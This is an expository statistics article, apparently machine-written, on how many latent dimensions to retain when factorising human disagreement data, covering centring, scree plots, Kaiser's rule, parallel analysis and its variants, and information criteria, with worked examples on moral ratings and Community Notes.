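# Choosing how many latent value dimensions to retain when factorising human disagreement

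## What is being counted when human disagreement is factorised?

Factorising disagreement summarises how people differ in their judgements. Researchers ask many people to judge the same things, such as moral cases, questionnaire statements or pairs of AI responses. They then look for a few underlying patterns, called dimensions or axes, that account for most of the differences. Political scientists use the method to place legislators on a left–right scale from their votes, and psychologists use it to sort moral attitudes into a small set of "foundations".

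Analysts usually decide how many dimensions to keep by using a retention rule, which is any procedure that turns data into a number of dimensions. Published numbers for moral judgement range from two to seven. What such a number means depends on how the analyst prepared the data, which model they fitted, and what they meant by "how many".

### From answers to a disagreement matrix

Suppose five people rate how wrong four acts are, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong). Sources call such people respondents, raters or users. Here they are annotators, and each thing they judge is an item. The ratings below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

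| Annotator | Factory owner ignores a safety rule | Landlord evicts a sick tenant | Soldier refuses a lawful order | Man burns his country's flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Eli | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Item average | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Much of this table records agreement. All five annotators think the acts are wrong to some degree, and on average they find the soldier's act the worst. To isolate the disagreement, the analyst subtracts each item's average from every score in its column. This step is called centring, and it produces the disagreement matrix. Ada's 9 for the factory owner becomes +3, Dev's 4 becomes −2, and Cara, who gave the average score for every item, has a row of zeros.

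Factorising the raw ratings without first subtracting the item averages gives three dimensions instead of two. The squares of the twenty raw ratings add up to 778, of which 730 lies along a single direction, the one that follows the item averages (6, 6, 7, 5). All five annotators have the same position on that direction, so the leading dimension would account for 94 per cent of the total without distinguishing between them. The two dimensions along which the annotators differ would come after it, with 40 and 8.

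The separation is this clean only because of the numbers in the table. In general, the covariance matrix of the centred data equals its uncentred counterpart minus the products of the item averages (Honeine, 2014, *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*). Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, find that the leading uncentred direction is close to the direction of the averages when the averages are large compared with the gap between the largest and smallest variances in the centred data. Questionnaires on which most people lean the same way easily meet that condition. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the leading uncentred direction is in practice almost parallel to the averages. Where the condition fails, the uncentred dimensions mix the averages with the disagreements and have no simple interpretation.

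Plain subtraction works when every annotator answers every item. With gaps in the table, an item's average depends on who happened to rate it. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X, has this problem on a large scale, since its annotators choose which notes to rate. The model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, built for it (Birdwatch was the system's earlier name) therefore estimates the averages and the disagreement together:

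predicted rating = overall level + annotator's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (annotator's position × note's loading)

Subtracting the first three terms centres the ratings, and only the last term describes disagreement about particular notes. This model removes more than the disagreement matrix does, because it also removes each annotator's leniency, their tendency to rate everything high or low. If the analyst subtracts only item averages, differences in leniency stay in the data and may appear as a separate dimension. Leniency doesn't differ in the table of five, where every annotator's four ratings average 6.

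### Loadings, positions and eigenvalues

Principal component analysis, the most common way of factorising such a matrix, finds the weighting of the items that gives the annotators' scores the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. For the four cases the best weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½, which give the annotators scores of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, with a variance of 10. The analysis then finds the best weighting perpendicular to the first, which contrasts the factory owner with the landlord and gives scores with a variance of 2.

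These variances are the eigenvalues, each of which is the amount of variance between annotators along one dimension of the data. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the item variances, here 3.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 12. The first dimension accounts for 83 per cent of the disagreement and the second for 17 per cent. After rescaling to whole numbers, the solution fits into one table.

| | Factory | Landlord | Soldier | Flag | Position on dimension 1 | Position on dimension 2 |
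|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eli | −1 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Loading on dimension 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | | |
| Loading on dimension 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

The loadings show how strongly each item depends on a dimension, and in which direction. Each entry is the annotator's position multiplied by the item's loading, summed over the dimensions. Ada's entry for the factory owner is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. The full matrix is therefore the product of a narrow table of positions and a wide table of loadings, called a low-rank product. Storing the two tables instead of the matrix makes little difference for twenty numbers, but with a thousand annotators and a hundred items, two dimensions replace 100,000 entries with 2,200.

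Keeping one dimension instead of two would lose a sixth of the variance and change how particular people are described. In her ratings, Ada condemned the factory owner three points more than average and the landlord one point more, but the first dimension alone would put both at two points above average.

### Components, factors and logistic models

Principal components describe all the variance in the data, including variance that belongs to only one item. Suppose the annotators also judge a fifth case, a man who breeds dogs for fighting, and rate it 6, 6, 1, 6 and 6. The 1 is from Cara, who hardly objects to this case and is average on the other four. The ratings for the fifth case have a variance of 5 and are uncorrelated with the ratings for the others. Principal component analysis therefore returns a new dimension with an eigenvalue of 5. This dimension ranks above the contrast between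 factory owner and landlord, although it reflects one person's view of one case.

Common factor analysis would not count the dog-fighting case as a dimension. It models each answer as the sum of a part that depends on shared dimensions and a part unique to the item. The covariance of the items is then BBᵀ + Ψ, where B contains the loadings and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with one unique variance per item. The shared dimensions explain only how items vary together. Answers to the dog-fighting case don't vary with answers to any other item, so all of their variance goes into Ψ. Psychologists who want to find attitudes behind several questions therefore tend to prefer factor analysis to principal component analysis. The two methods give similar answers when unique variances are small or about equal across items. When unique variances are very unequal, the methods can give different numbers of dimensions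 for the same data.

Many datasets contain only binary answers, such as helpful or unhelpful, or response A or response B. A sum of products is an awkward model for these because it can predict a probability below zero or above one. Logistic factorisation passes the sum z through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose value always lies between zero and one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to predict which of two AI responses a person will choose. Each annotator has a set of weights and each pair of responses has a matching set of features. The model multiplies each weight by its feature, adds the products, and applies the logistic function to get the probability that the annotator chooses the first response. If an annotator has weights 1 and −0.5 and a pair has features 2 and 1, the sum is 1.5 and the probability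 is 82 per cent. For an annotator with weights −1 and −0.5, the probability is 8 per cent.

That formula has no separate term for an item's average. The same weights and features must represent both what most annotators prefer and where they disagree, so one of the fitted dimensions may record mainly consensus. The number of dimensions in such a model is therefore not directly comparable with the number from a disagreement matrix, and the two can differ by one for this reason alone.

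### Why the data do not name the axes

In the solution for the first four cases, dimension 1 can be read as setting harm to vulnerable people against disobedience and disrespect, and dimension 2 as separating harm at work from harm in housing. Another solution fits equally well. It uses each annotator's entry for the factory owner as their position on the first axis, and their entry for the landlord as their position on the second. The loadings are then 1, 0, −½, −½ on the first axis and 0, 1, −½, −½ on the second. Ada's entry for the soldier is still 3 × (−½) + 1 × (−½) = −2, and the other nineteen entries are also unchanged. The new axes can be read differently, as people weighing two separate kinds of harm against authority.

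This holds for any factorisation. Write P for the table of positions and L for the table of loadings. For any invertible matrix R (one whose effect another matrix can undo),

PL = (PR⁻¹)(RL)

The right-hand side has new positions and new loadings but the same product. Shenfeld and colleagues note the same identity for their model, since the logistic function receives only the product. The invertible matrix can rotate the axes, stretch them or tilt them towards each other, but it cannot turn two dimensions into one. So the data can fix the number of dimensions and the space they span, while the choice of axes within that space is a convention. Principal component analysis makes its axes perpendicular and orders them by variance. Psychologists often rotate the result again so that each item loads heavily on as few dimensions as possible.

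Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a two-dimensional version of the model to 212.9 million Community Notes ratings by 1.07 million annotators. They fixed the rotation by the variance convention and interpreted the first axis as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions. Under that convention the main axis was very stable, moving by about 0.14 degrees when they resampled the notes 400 times. They also estimated annotators' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on these topics. The second dimension improved the predictions considerably, but it correlated about equally strongly with the first (−0.26) and second (0.26) axes of the main analysis. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that a second dimension of viewpoint carries over between topics, but that the test does not identify it as trust in institutions.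 The result is therefore stronger evidence for retaining two dimensions than for either interpretation of them.

### Lasting differences and passing ones

Each cell of a disagreement matrix usually contains one answer, given once. If Ada rated the factory owner again next month, she might choose 7 instead of 9. Factorisation partly protects against this because random changes of mind on different items are unrelated. They form no pattern across items, so they end up in the part of the data that the dimensions don't explain. Lasting opinions about a single case, such as Cara's view of dog-fighting, end up there too, and with one answer per cell the analyst cannot tell the two apart. Factorisation does not protect against a mood or a misreading of the instructions that affects everything an annotator answers in one sitting, because the effect can look just like a dimension.

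Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous answer per person to a binary choice reveals little about an item. An even split could come from two firm camps of equal size, from everyone choosing at random, or from nobody having a preference and the form forcing them to pick. Repeated answers from the same annotators can distinguish firm camps from random choice. Suppose two different annotators disagree half the time. If people never contradict their own earlier answers, all of the disagreement is lasting, and if they do so half the time, none of it is. If they do so 20 per cent of the time, the gap of 30 percentage points measures the lasting part. With answers coded as +1 and −1, as in the paper, this gap is exactly half the variance between people's average answers. The proof assumes that, given a person's lasting view, their second answer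 is independent of their first. Annotators who remember their first answer would break that assumption and make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

Annotators can disagree consistently for reasons other than their values. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of annotators who disagree about AI responses, sorts the causes into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Only errors are plainly noise, so a stable dimension in such data might reflect a preference for short answers or a habit of reading vague requests in a certain way. Repeated answers from the same annotators would confirm that the difference lasts, but would not show whether it reflects values.

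### The running example

A table with five people is too small to show how retention rules behave, so the running example is an invented population that judges 30 items. This idealised example assumes that positions and noise are normally distributed and that every annotator answers every item, and its calculations rely on large-sample approximations. Real questionnaire data meet none of these conditions exactly.

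Each answer in the example is the sum of a part that depends on three dimensions and independent noise with variance 1 on every item. The noise represents everything the dimensions do not account for, including both inconsistency and lasting opinions about single items. *Sample eigenvalue based detection of high-dimensional signals in white noise* (Nadakuditi and Edelman, 2007) studies the same model in signal processing, with sensors in place of items and moments of measurement in place of annotators. If the entire population were surveyed, the 30 eigenvalues would be 6, 2.5 and 1.3, followed by 27 of exactly 1. The first three are the signal strengths of the dimensions, defined as their eigenvalues in the whole population with the noise variance set to 1.

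Each signal strength includes the noise along its direction. Real differences between annotators account for 5 of the 6 units on the strongest dimension, but only 0.3 of the 1.3 on the weakest. Across all three dimensions, these differences account for 6.8 of the total variance of 36.8, or about 18 per cent. Calculations with the running example use 200 annotators unless otherwise stated.

### Three meanings of "how many"

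The population in the running example has three dimensions by construction. The number is harder to determine for a real population. It depends on the items, because people can't show a disagreement that the questionnaire never raises, and four items can yield at most four dimensions. It also depends on the circumstances in which people answer. Andreou and Sirivianos cite work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showing that, under strong party polarisation, a single dimension can fit legislators' votes well even if the legislators differ on several issues. A real population may also have no clear last dimension, only a long series of progressively weaker ones.

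A sample can reveal fewer dimensions than the population has. Nadakuditi and Edelman define the "effective number" of signals as the number whose strength is more than 1 + √(items ÷ annotators) times the noise variance. With 30 items and 200 annotators, this threshold is 1.39 times the noise variance. If the population has three dimensions, with strengths of 6, 2.5 and 1.3 times the noise variance, only the first two pass and the effective number is two. In the large-sample limit, no method that uses only the sample's eigenvalues can reliably detect the third, so an analyst who reports two dimensions has not miscalculated. Methods that use extra knowledge about how the items load may do better.

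Fitting a model with a given number of dimensions is not evidence that the data contain that many. Andreou and Sirivianos randomly shuffled the ratings, which destroyed any link between annotators and their opinions, and fitted two dimensions again. The model still returned two dimensions, each with half of the variance.

How many dimensions are useful depends on the task. Community Notes uses one by design, and according to Andreou and Sirivianos, its documentation says this is to avoid overfitting. Their own test on held-out ratings supports two, with at most a weak third. In a film recommender, an extra dimension would only make predictions slightly better. In Community Notes, the number of dimensions determines which disagreements the publication rule takes into account, because the system publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. With a second dimension,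 the platform would have to decide whether a note needs support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more permissive.

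## How do scree plots and parallel analysis read a number off the eigenvalues?

The oldest retention rules use only the list of eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A dimension along which annotators really differ should have a larger eigenvalue than one that contains only noise, so the analyst looks for the point where the real dimensions end and the noise begins.

Most of these rules work on correlations instead of covariances. The analyst divides each column of the disagreement matrix by its standard deviation, which gives every item a variance of 1. With 30 items, the eigenvalues then add up to 30 and average 1.

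### The scree test

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed the scree test in 1966. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and joins the points. The line usually falls steeply and then flattens, like a cliff with loose rock (scree) at its foot. The analyst keeps the dimensions on the steep part of the line and discards the rest.

The scree test assumes that real dimensions are much stronger than noise, and that noise eigenvalues decline smoothly. The analyst has to judge where the line bends. For a sample of 200 annotators from the running example, the idealised calculation gives eigenvalues near 6.2, 2.8, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6 in units of the noise variance, with small steps after that. The largest drop comes after the first eigenvalue, so an analyst who uses that drop as the cutoff keeps one dimension. Another analyst might lay a ruler along the flat part of the line and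 keep two, because 2.8 is the last point clearly above the ruler. Some plots have several bends. The axes also have no standard scale, so the same data can look steep in one program and flat in another.

### Eigenvalues above one

Kaiser's rule, named after the psychometrician Henry Kaiser, works without a plot. It keeps every dimension whose eigenvalue in the correlation matrix is greater than 1. If the items were uncorrelated in the population, every eigenvalue would equal 1, so a dimension worth keeping should account for more variance than a single item. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) also describes Kaiser's more technical reason, that scores on a component have positive reliability only if its eigenvalue is above 1.

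Both arguments apply to a whole population. In a sample, some items correlate by chance, which pushes the leading eigenvalues above 1 and the last ones below it. Braeken and van Assen give the range within which the eigenvalues of pure noise should fall when there are many annotators and items:

(1 − √(items ÷ annotators))² to (1 + √(items ÷ annotators))²

With 30 items and 200 annotators, the noise eigenvalues range from 0.38 to 1.92, and the upper end is the noise edge. The same theory puts about 14 of the 30 eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule would give about 14 dimensions when there are none. More data narrows the range but doesn't solve this problem. With 25 times as many annotators as items, the range is still 0.64 to 1.44, and nearly half of the eigenvalues remain above 1.

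The rule does somewhat better in the running example, because the real dimensions take up part of the total variance and leave less for the noise. If all items have the same variance, a correlation eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to 1.23 in noise units. About eight noise eigenvalues still exceed that, so the rule retains about ten dimensions, including the two strongest real ones, when the population has three.

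Kaiser's rule can also miss dimensions, even with data on the whole population. Suppose a questionnaire measures two moral attitudes with four items each, every item has a loading of 0.4 on its own attitude, and the attitudes correlate at 0.8. Braeken and van Assen's formula for the second population eigenvalue gives

1 + (3 × 0.4²) − (4 × 0.8 × 0.4²) = 0.97

The rule would keep one dimension although there are two.

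McArdle (2016), in slides on the history of the problem, quotes the psychologist Bill Revelle as saying that no rule for the number of factors is best, but that this one is the worst. It is popular largely because general statistical packages such as SPSS and SAS use it by default. Researchers who know its faults still report it. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* used it as a first heuristic while noting that it retains too many factors, then added parallel analysis and a scree test.

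### Fixed shares of explained variance

Analysts also commonly choose a share of the variance, such as 80 per cent, and keep enough dimensions to account for it. In the table of five annotators, the leading dimension accounted for 83 per cent of the disagreement, so an analyst would keep one dimension if the chosen share were 80 per cent and two if it were 90 per cent.

Retaining enough dimensions to reach a fixed share of the variance assumes that the discarded part of the data is small, which is rarely true of individual opinions. In the running example, the two leading dimensions of a sample account for only 24 per cent of the variance. Reaching 50 per cent takes about eight dimensions, and reaching 80 per cent takes 18 or 19. Surveying the entire population would make these counts worse, raising them to 12 and 23, because each of the 27 directions that contain only noise would then hold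 2.7 per cent of the variance and the analyst would have to add them one by one to reach the target. A fixed share can be a sensible target for compressing a table with a known loss, but it does not estimate how many dimensions lie behind the answers.

### A scree decision about 63 countries

Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, used scree plots to compare moral opinion around the world with GPT-4's estimates of it. The opinion data came from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in which people rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They calculated the average rating for each of 18 issues in each of 63 countries, and asked GPT-4 to estimate the same averages.

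Based on the plots, they kept two dimensions for the survey and one for GPT-4. In the survey, issues such as abortion, divorce, homosexuality and casual sex load on one dimension, while violence, theft, bribery and tax cheating load on the other. GPT-4's single dimension places these two groups at opposite ends, implying that the countries that accept divorce are also those that condemn bribery most. Across countries, the average scores for the two groups correlate at −0.86 in GPT-4's estimates and at 0.14 in the survey, which is not significantly different from zero.

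Reading the survey's scree plot took little judgement. If the published loadings are those of principal components, the first two eigenvalues are about 8 and 6 out of a total of 18, which leaves about 4 for the other sixteen dimensions together. Other rules give less clear answers. The survey's two dimensions account for 78 per cent of the variance, and so does GPT-4's single one. A cut-off of 75 per cent would reproduce the published counts, but 80 per cent would add at least one dimension to each. Kaiser's rule, which keeps eigenvalues above 1, might also add a dimension to the survey. Attitudes to the death penalty hardly load on either of the two dimensions that Strimling and colleagues kept, and the unexplained variance in that item alone puts the third eigenvalue at 0.94 or more.

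The rows of this table are countries, not individual annotators. Averaging within each country removes the differences between its people and most of the noise in their answers, which helps to explain why two dimensions account for so much of the variance. The dimensions that separate countries may not be the ones that separate people within a country. For instance, people who excuse tax cheating might also be more likely to excuse casual sex, even if the national averages for the two are unrelated. The count of two describes differences between national averages, so a study of individuals could reasonably find a different number.

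### Horn's parallel analysis

The psychologist John Horn wanted to keep the reasoning behind Kaiser's rule and correct it for sampling. Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, argued that part of each leading eigenvalue comes from sampling error. The analysis makes this worse by choosing the weights that give the largest variance in the sample, which means that it takes advantage of chance correlations. Horn proposed estimating this part from random numbers and subtracting it. Comparing each eigenvalue with its random counterpart has the same effect, and later authors named the procedure parallel analysis. It has five steps:

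1. Calculate the correlation matrix of the real data and sort its eigenvalues.
2. Make a comparison table with the same number of annotators and items but no dimensions. Either draw random numbers or shuffle each column of the real table separately.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the comparison table and sort them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then set a threshold for each rank. The threshold for the second eigenvalue, for example, could be the average of all the second-largest eigenvalues from the comparison tables.
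5. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the threshold for the largest, the second with the threshold for the second, and so on. Stop at the first eigenvalue that fails and keep the dimensions before it.

Shuffling works because it separates each person's answers. Ada's rating of the factory owner might end up in Dev's row, and her rating of the landlord in Cara's. Every item keeps the same answers, but a row no longer describes one person, so any remaining pattern across items is a coincidence. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled Community Notes ratings, their model still returned two dimensions. Parallel analysis measures how large such accidental dimensions are and keeps only the dimensions in the original data that are larger.

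John McArdle recalls, in a commentary on the website of the journal Psychometrika, that Horn thought of parallel analysis as a temporary fix until statisticians developed something more formal. Horn tried it on 65 measures of ability from 297 people. Parallel analysis gave nine dimensions, while Kaiser's rule gave 16.

### Parallel analysis in the running example

The running example is idealised and uses normally distributed data. The following values are large-sample approximations in units of the noise variance, and the last column also assumes that all items have the same total variance.

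| Eigenvalue | Whole population | Sample of 200 | Noise edge | Average in shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Second | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Third | 1.3 | about 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

If the analyst knows that the noise variance is 1, the natural threshold is the noise edge, which is roughly the largest eigenvalue that noise alone produces. Here it is about 1.9, and the two leading eigenvalues are well above it. The third eigenvalue is also about 1.9, so the third dimension, with a signal strength of only 1.3, can't be distinguished from noise. The analyst keeps two dimensions and misses the third.

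In practice nobody knows the noise variance, so parallel analysis uses shuffled data instead. Each shuffled column keeps its item's total variance, which averages 1.23 because it includes the contribution of the real dimensions. This raises every threshold by 23 per cent. Comparing eigenvalues by rank lowers the third threshold, because the third-largest noise eigenvalue is smaller than the largest. The two effects nearly cancel at the third rank, where the threshold is about 2.0. The result is again two dimensions, although the margin is narrow enough that some samples would give three.

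### Choices that change the answer

*Determining the Number of Factors Using Parallel Analysis and Its Recent Variants* (Lim and Jahng, 2019) compared 13 parallel analysis procedures. These procedures can give different numbers of dimensions for the same data, so "we used parallel analysis" does not fully describe what an analyst did.

Horn used the average of the comparison eigenvalues as the threshold, but many later analysts have used the 95th percentile. For the largest of 30 eigenvalues from 200 annotators, the idealised average is about 1.84 and the 95th percentile is about 1.98. If the data contain no dimensions, using the average retains a false one in nearly half of samples, compared with one in twenty for the 95th percentile. However, the 95th percentile is also more likely to miss weak real dimensions. Lim and Jahng cite studies in which the percentile was generally more accurate,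 but *Risky Business*, an article on the factor analysis of surveys, cites a later evaluation that found no clear support for it.

Some analysts use 19 shuffles and require the real eigenvalue to exceed all 19 shuffled ones. If there are no dimensions, the real eigenvalue is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has a 5 per cent chance of coming first.

**Component or common-factor eigenvalues.** Horn's version uses the eigenvalues of the full correlation matrix, which include each item's unique variance. Psychologists who want only the shared variance replace each 1 on the matrix's diagonal with an estimate of the proportion of that item's variance shared with the other items, commonly the proportion the other items can predict. They do the same to the comparison data.

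The common-factor version has a better theoretical basis. If the analyst knew the exact shared variances in the population, the number of positive eigenvalues would equal the number of dimensions, and the rest would be zero. This does not hold for sample estimates, which often produce negative eigenvalues, even though a variance cannot be negative. According to *Searching for G*, a reanalysis of an intelligence test, the component version tends to keep only one dimension when the real dimensions correlate strongly, and the common-factor version can mislead when loadings are below 0.40.

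**Pearson or polychoric correlations.** Moral questionnaires usually offer a few ordered answers, such as "disagree" to "agree". Ordinary (Pearson) correlations treat the answer codes as measurements, which can create false dimensions when some items receive mostly high answers and others mostly low ones. Items with the same skew then correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, even if all the items measure the same attitude. Psychologists call these false dimensions difficulty factors because they first found them in tests with easy and hard questions. A moral questionnaire that mixes acts almost everyone condemns with acts almost everyone accepts could also produce them.

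Polychoric correlations are estimates of the correlations between the continuous opinions assumed to lie behind people's answers. They reduce the problem of skew, but because each is estimated separately, together they can form a matrix with negative eigenvalues, which no real set of opinions could have. Software then smooths the matrix, meaning it adjusts the matrix until it is valid. In their simulations, Lim and Jahng had to smooth 13,345 of 84,000 matrices, or 16 per cent. They also converted the random data into the same answer categories before calculating polychoric correlations, so that the thresholds reflected the same estimation error as the data.

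Parallel analysis can generate its comparison data from random normal numbers, which is convenient, or by shuffling the answers to each item, which preserves their distribution. With Pearson correlations the choice usually makes little difference, because the eigenvalues of noise depend mainly on the number of annotators and items. Braeken and van Assen report that the theoretical range for these eigenvalues works well even for small datasets and answers that are not normally distributed.

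Neither method corrects for noise that affects several items at once, such as an annotator's mood. Shuffling removes the correlations this noise creates, just as it removes those due to values, and random numbers never contain them. The noise can therefore produce an eigenvalue above the threshold, and the analyst then keeps a dimension that reflects noise.

### The wrong comparison after the first dimension

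Parallel analysis compares every eigenvalue with eigenvalues from data that have no dimensions. That is the right comparison for testing whether the data contain any dimensions at all, which is what the analyst uses the largest eigenvalue to decide. Once the analyst has accepted one dimension, the right comparison for the second eigenvalue is with data that have exactly one dimension.

The two comparisons differ because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix have a fixed sum, which is 30 in the running example. The leading dimension accounts for about 5 of that, so the other 29 eigenvalues average 0.86. In data without dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is only about 1.8, so the others average 0.97. Parallel analysis therefore sets the threshold too high from the second eigenvalue onward.

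A strong enough first dimension can cause parallel analysis to drop a second one. Suppose the leading dimension in the running example had a signal strength of 30 instead of 6, with everything else unchanged. The average variance of an item would rise from 1.2 to 2.0, and the threshold for the second eigenvalue from 2.1 to 3.5. The second eigenvalue would still be about 2.8, well above the noise edge of 1.9, but it would now fall below the threshold, so parallel analysis would retain one dimension instead of two. Data on disagreement can easily have a first dimension this dominant, such as a left–right divide, or leniency if the analyst has not removed it.

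Correlated dimensions cause a similar problem, especially when each has only a few items. Principal components must be uncorrelated, so the first component captures what the dimensions have in common and leaves little for the second. Braeken and van Assen simulated samples of 100 people answering eight items, four for each of two dimensions that correlated at 0.6. With loadings of 0.4, the second eigenvalue averaged 1.26. The theory of noise eigenvalues predicts about the same value for data of that size with no underlying dimensions, so parallel analysis would often miss the second dimension.

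### Revised parallel analysis and comparison data

Revised parallel analysis changes the comparison at each step. To test for a third dimension, the analyst fits a two-dimensional model to the real data and simulates datasets from it. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* explains that these datasets have the fitted model's loadings and the same number of people and items as the real data. Their third eigenvalues show what to expect if there are only two dimensions. If the real third eigenvalue exceeds the mean or 95th percentile of the simulated ones, the analyst accepts a third dimension and repeats the test for a fourth.

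Lim and Jahng illustrate the difference with a simulated sample of 100 people and two dimensions that correlate at 0.5. Eight items measure one dimension and four measure the other. The second eigenvalue falls below the 95th percentile for data with no dimensions, so the original method finds only one. But it is above the 95th percentile for data with one dimension, so the revised method correctly finds two.

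The correction makes every later threshold depend on a model that the analyst has estimated from the same data, so errors in the loadings carry over into the comparison. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, a simulation study, used component eigenvalues for the revised method because earlier work had found that the common-factor version performed much worse. Lim and Jahng found little evidence in their simulations that the revision improves accuracy overall.

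The comparison data method, which John Ruscio and Brendan Roche introduced in 2012, compares the whole list of eigenvalues with lists from simulated data. The analyst builds an artificial population with one dimension whose answers to each item have the same distribution as the real ones. They draw 500 samples from it and measure how far each sample's eigenvalues are from the real ones. They then do the same for a population with two dimensions. If the second set of samples is significantly closer to the real data, the analyst tries three dimensions, and continues until adding one no longer makes the match significantly closer. The significance level is usually 0.30 instead of the conventional 0.05, which makes it easier to add a dimension. In Lim and Jahng's example, this method also gives two dimensions.

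Both methods reduce the excess strictness of parallel analysis, but neither can reliably recover the third dimension in the running example, which is too weak for any method that uses only the sample's eigenvalues.

### Why shuffling works, and when it fails

For decades, the case for parallel analysis rested on its performance in simulations. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gave a mathematical justification for the version that shuffles columns. The argument treats the data table as the sum of two tables, one for the dimensions and one for noise.

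Shuffling does not change the statistical properties of the noise, because the noise values in a column are interchangeable. It breaks up the strong patterns that the dimensions create across many items, leaving something like weak additional noise with no large eigenvalue of its own. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled table is therefore close to that of the noise alone. Dobriban proves that, as the dataset grows, parallel analysis keeps all dimensions whose eigenvalues are clearly above the noise edge and none whose eigenvalues are clearly below it. The proof does not cover eigenvalues at the edge, where the third one lies in the running example.

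The result requires many items, and each dimension must load on more than a few of them. Neither condition seems very demanding in practice. In Dobriban's simulations, parallel analysis made errors with three items but worked with ten. With 300 items, it usually found a dimension that loaded on only six.

A dimension that consists of a single item is different, because shuffling a column reorders its entries without changing its variance. In the earlier example, Cara's unusual view of dog-fighting produced a component with an eigenvalue of 5. If the columns are not divided by their standard deviations, shuffled versions of that table would also have an eigenvalue of at least 5, so Cara's component would not exceed the threshold and parallel analysis would not count it. This is useful when the analyst wants to ignore opinions about single cases.

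Dobriban's theory also explains why strong dimensions hide weaker ones, an effect he calls shadowing. Shuffling turns a dimension's variance into apparent noise, and stronger dimensions add more of it. Dobriban simulated two dimensions with 500 observations and 300 items. He kept the weaker one at a strength of 6 on the simulation's scale, which was easy to detect, and increased the other. Parallel analysis began to miss the weaker dimension when the stronger one passed 25, and missed it consistently above 35.

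Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, propose a remedy called deflation. After accepting a dimension, the analyst subtracts its estimated contribution from the data and calculates a new threshold from what is left. Dobriban and Owen also replace the shuffling with a direct calculation of the noise edge from the item variances, which is faster and always gives the same answer for the same data.

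In their simulations, deflation recovered the hidden dimensions but kept slightly too many on average. In the running example, subtracting the two leading dimensions lowers the average item variance from 1.23 to 0.93, below the true noise variance of 1, because the estimated dimensions have absorbed some noise. The threshold falls to about 1.8, so the third eigenvalue of 1.9 now passes, even though noise alone could have produced an eigenvalue that large.

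On real data the effect can be dramatic. Dobriban and Owen applied four versions of the method to genetic data on 1,043 people from 51 populations, with 9,730 genetic markers in place of items:

| Version | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|
| Shuffling, compared rank by rank | 212 |
| Calculated noise edge | 122 |
| Calculated noise edge with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation with a stricter threshold | 4 |

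The counts of 212 and 122 differ because comparison by rank lowers the threshold as the count rises. With deflation, removing each dimension lowered the threshold enough for the next to pass, until none were left. The strictest version keeps a dimension only if the data are good enough to estimate its direction accurately.

Dobriban and Owen consider 4 conservative. When they plotted people's positions, they saw clear clusters on at least the first eight dimensions and much less structure after that. They think it plausible that the dataset contains many more dimensions, since it includes so many populations, but conclude that 122 or 212 is far more than anyone could estimate well from it.

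## How do information criteria trade fit against the number of parameters?

Scree plots and parallel analysis use eigenvalues, while information criteria compare whole models. The analyst fits a model with one dimension, another with two, and so on, then scores each on its fit to the data, with a penalty for its number of parameters. This requires no plot or random comparison data, but the number of dimensions chosen depends on the size of the penalty. In the running example, the two usual penalties lead to different numbers.

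### Likelihood, deviance and the two penalties

The likelihood of a fitted model is the probability it gives to the data. Since the probability of thousands of answers together is extremely small, analysts take its logarithm and multiply by −2 to get the deviance, which is lower when the model fits better. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer an annotator chose, that answer adds −2 ln 0.8 = 0.45 to the deviance, compared with 1.39 if the probability were 0.5.

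Adding a dimension never raises the deviance of the best-fitting model, because the larger model could set all the new loadings to zero. The deviance alone would therefore always favour the largest model. The two usual criteria, named after Hirotugu Akaike (AIC) and after their Bayesian derivation (BIC), add a penalty:

AIC = deviance + 2 × number of parameters

BIC = deviance + ln n × number of parameters

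The analyst keeps the number of dimensions with the lowest AIC or BIC. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, and BIC adds ln n, where n is the number of annotators for a complete questionnaire. With 200 annotators, ln n is 5.3, so the BIC penalty is more than two and a half times the AIC penalty.

### The running example

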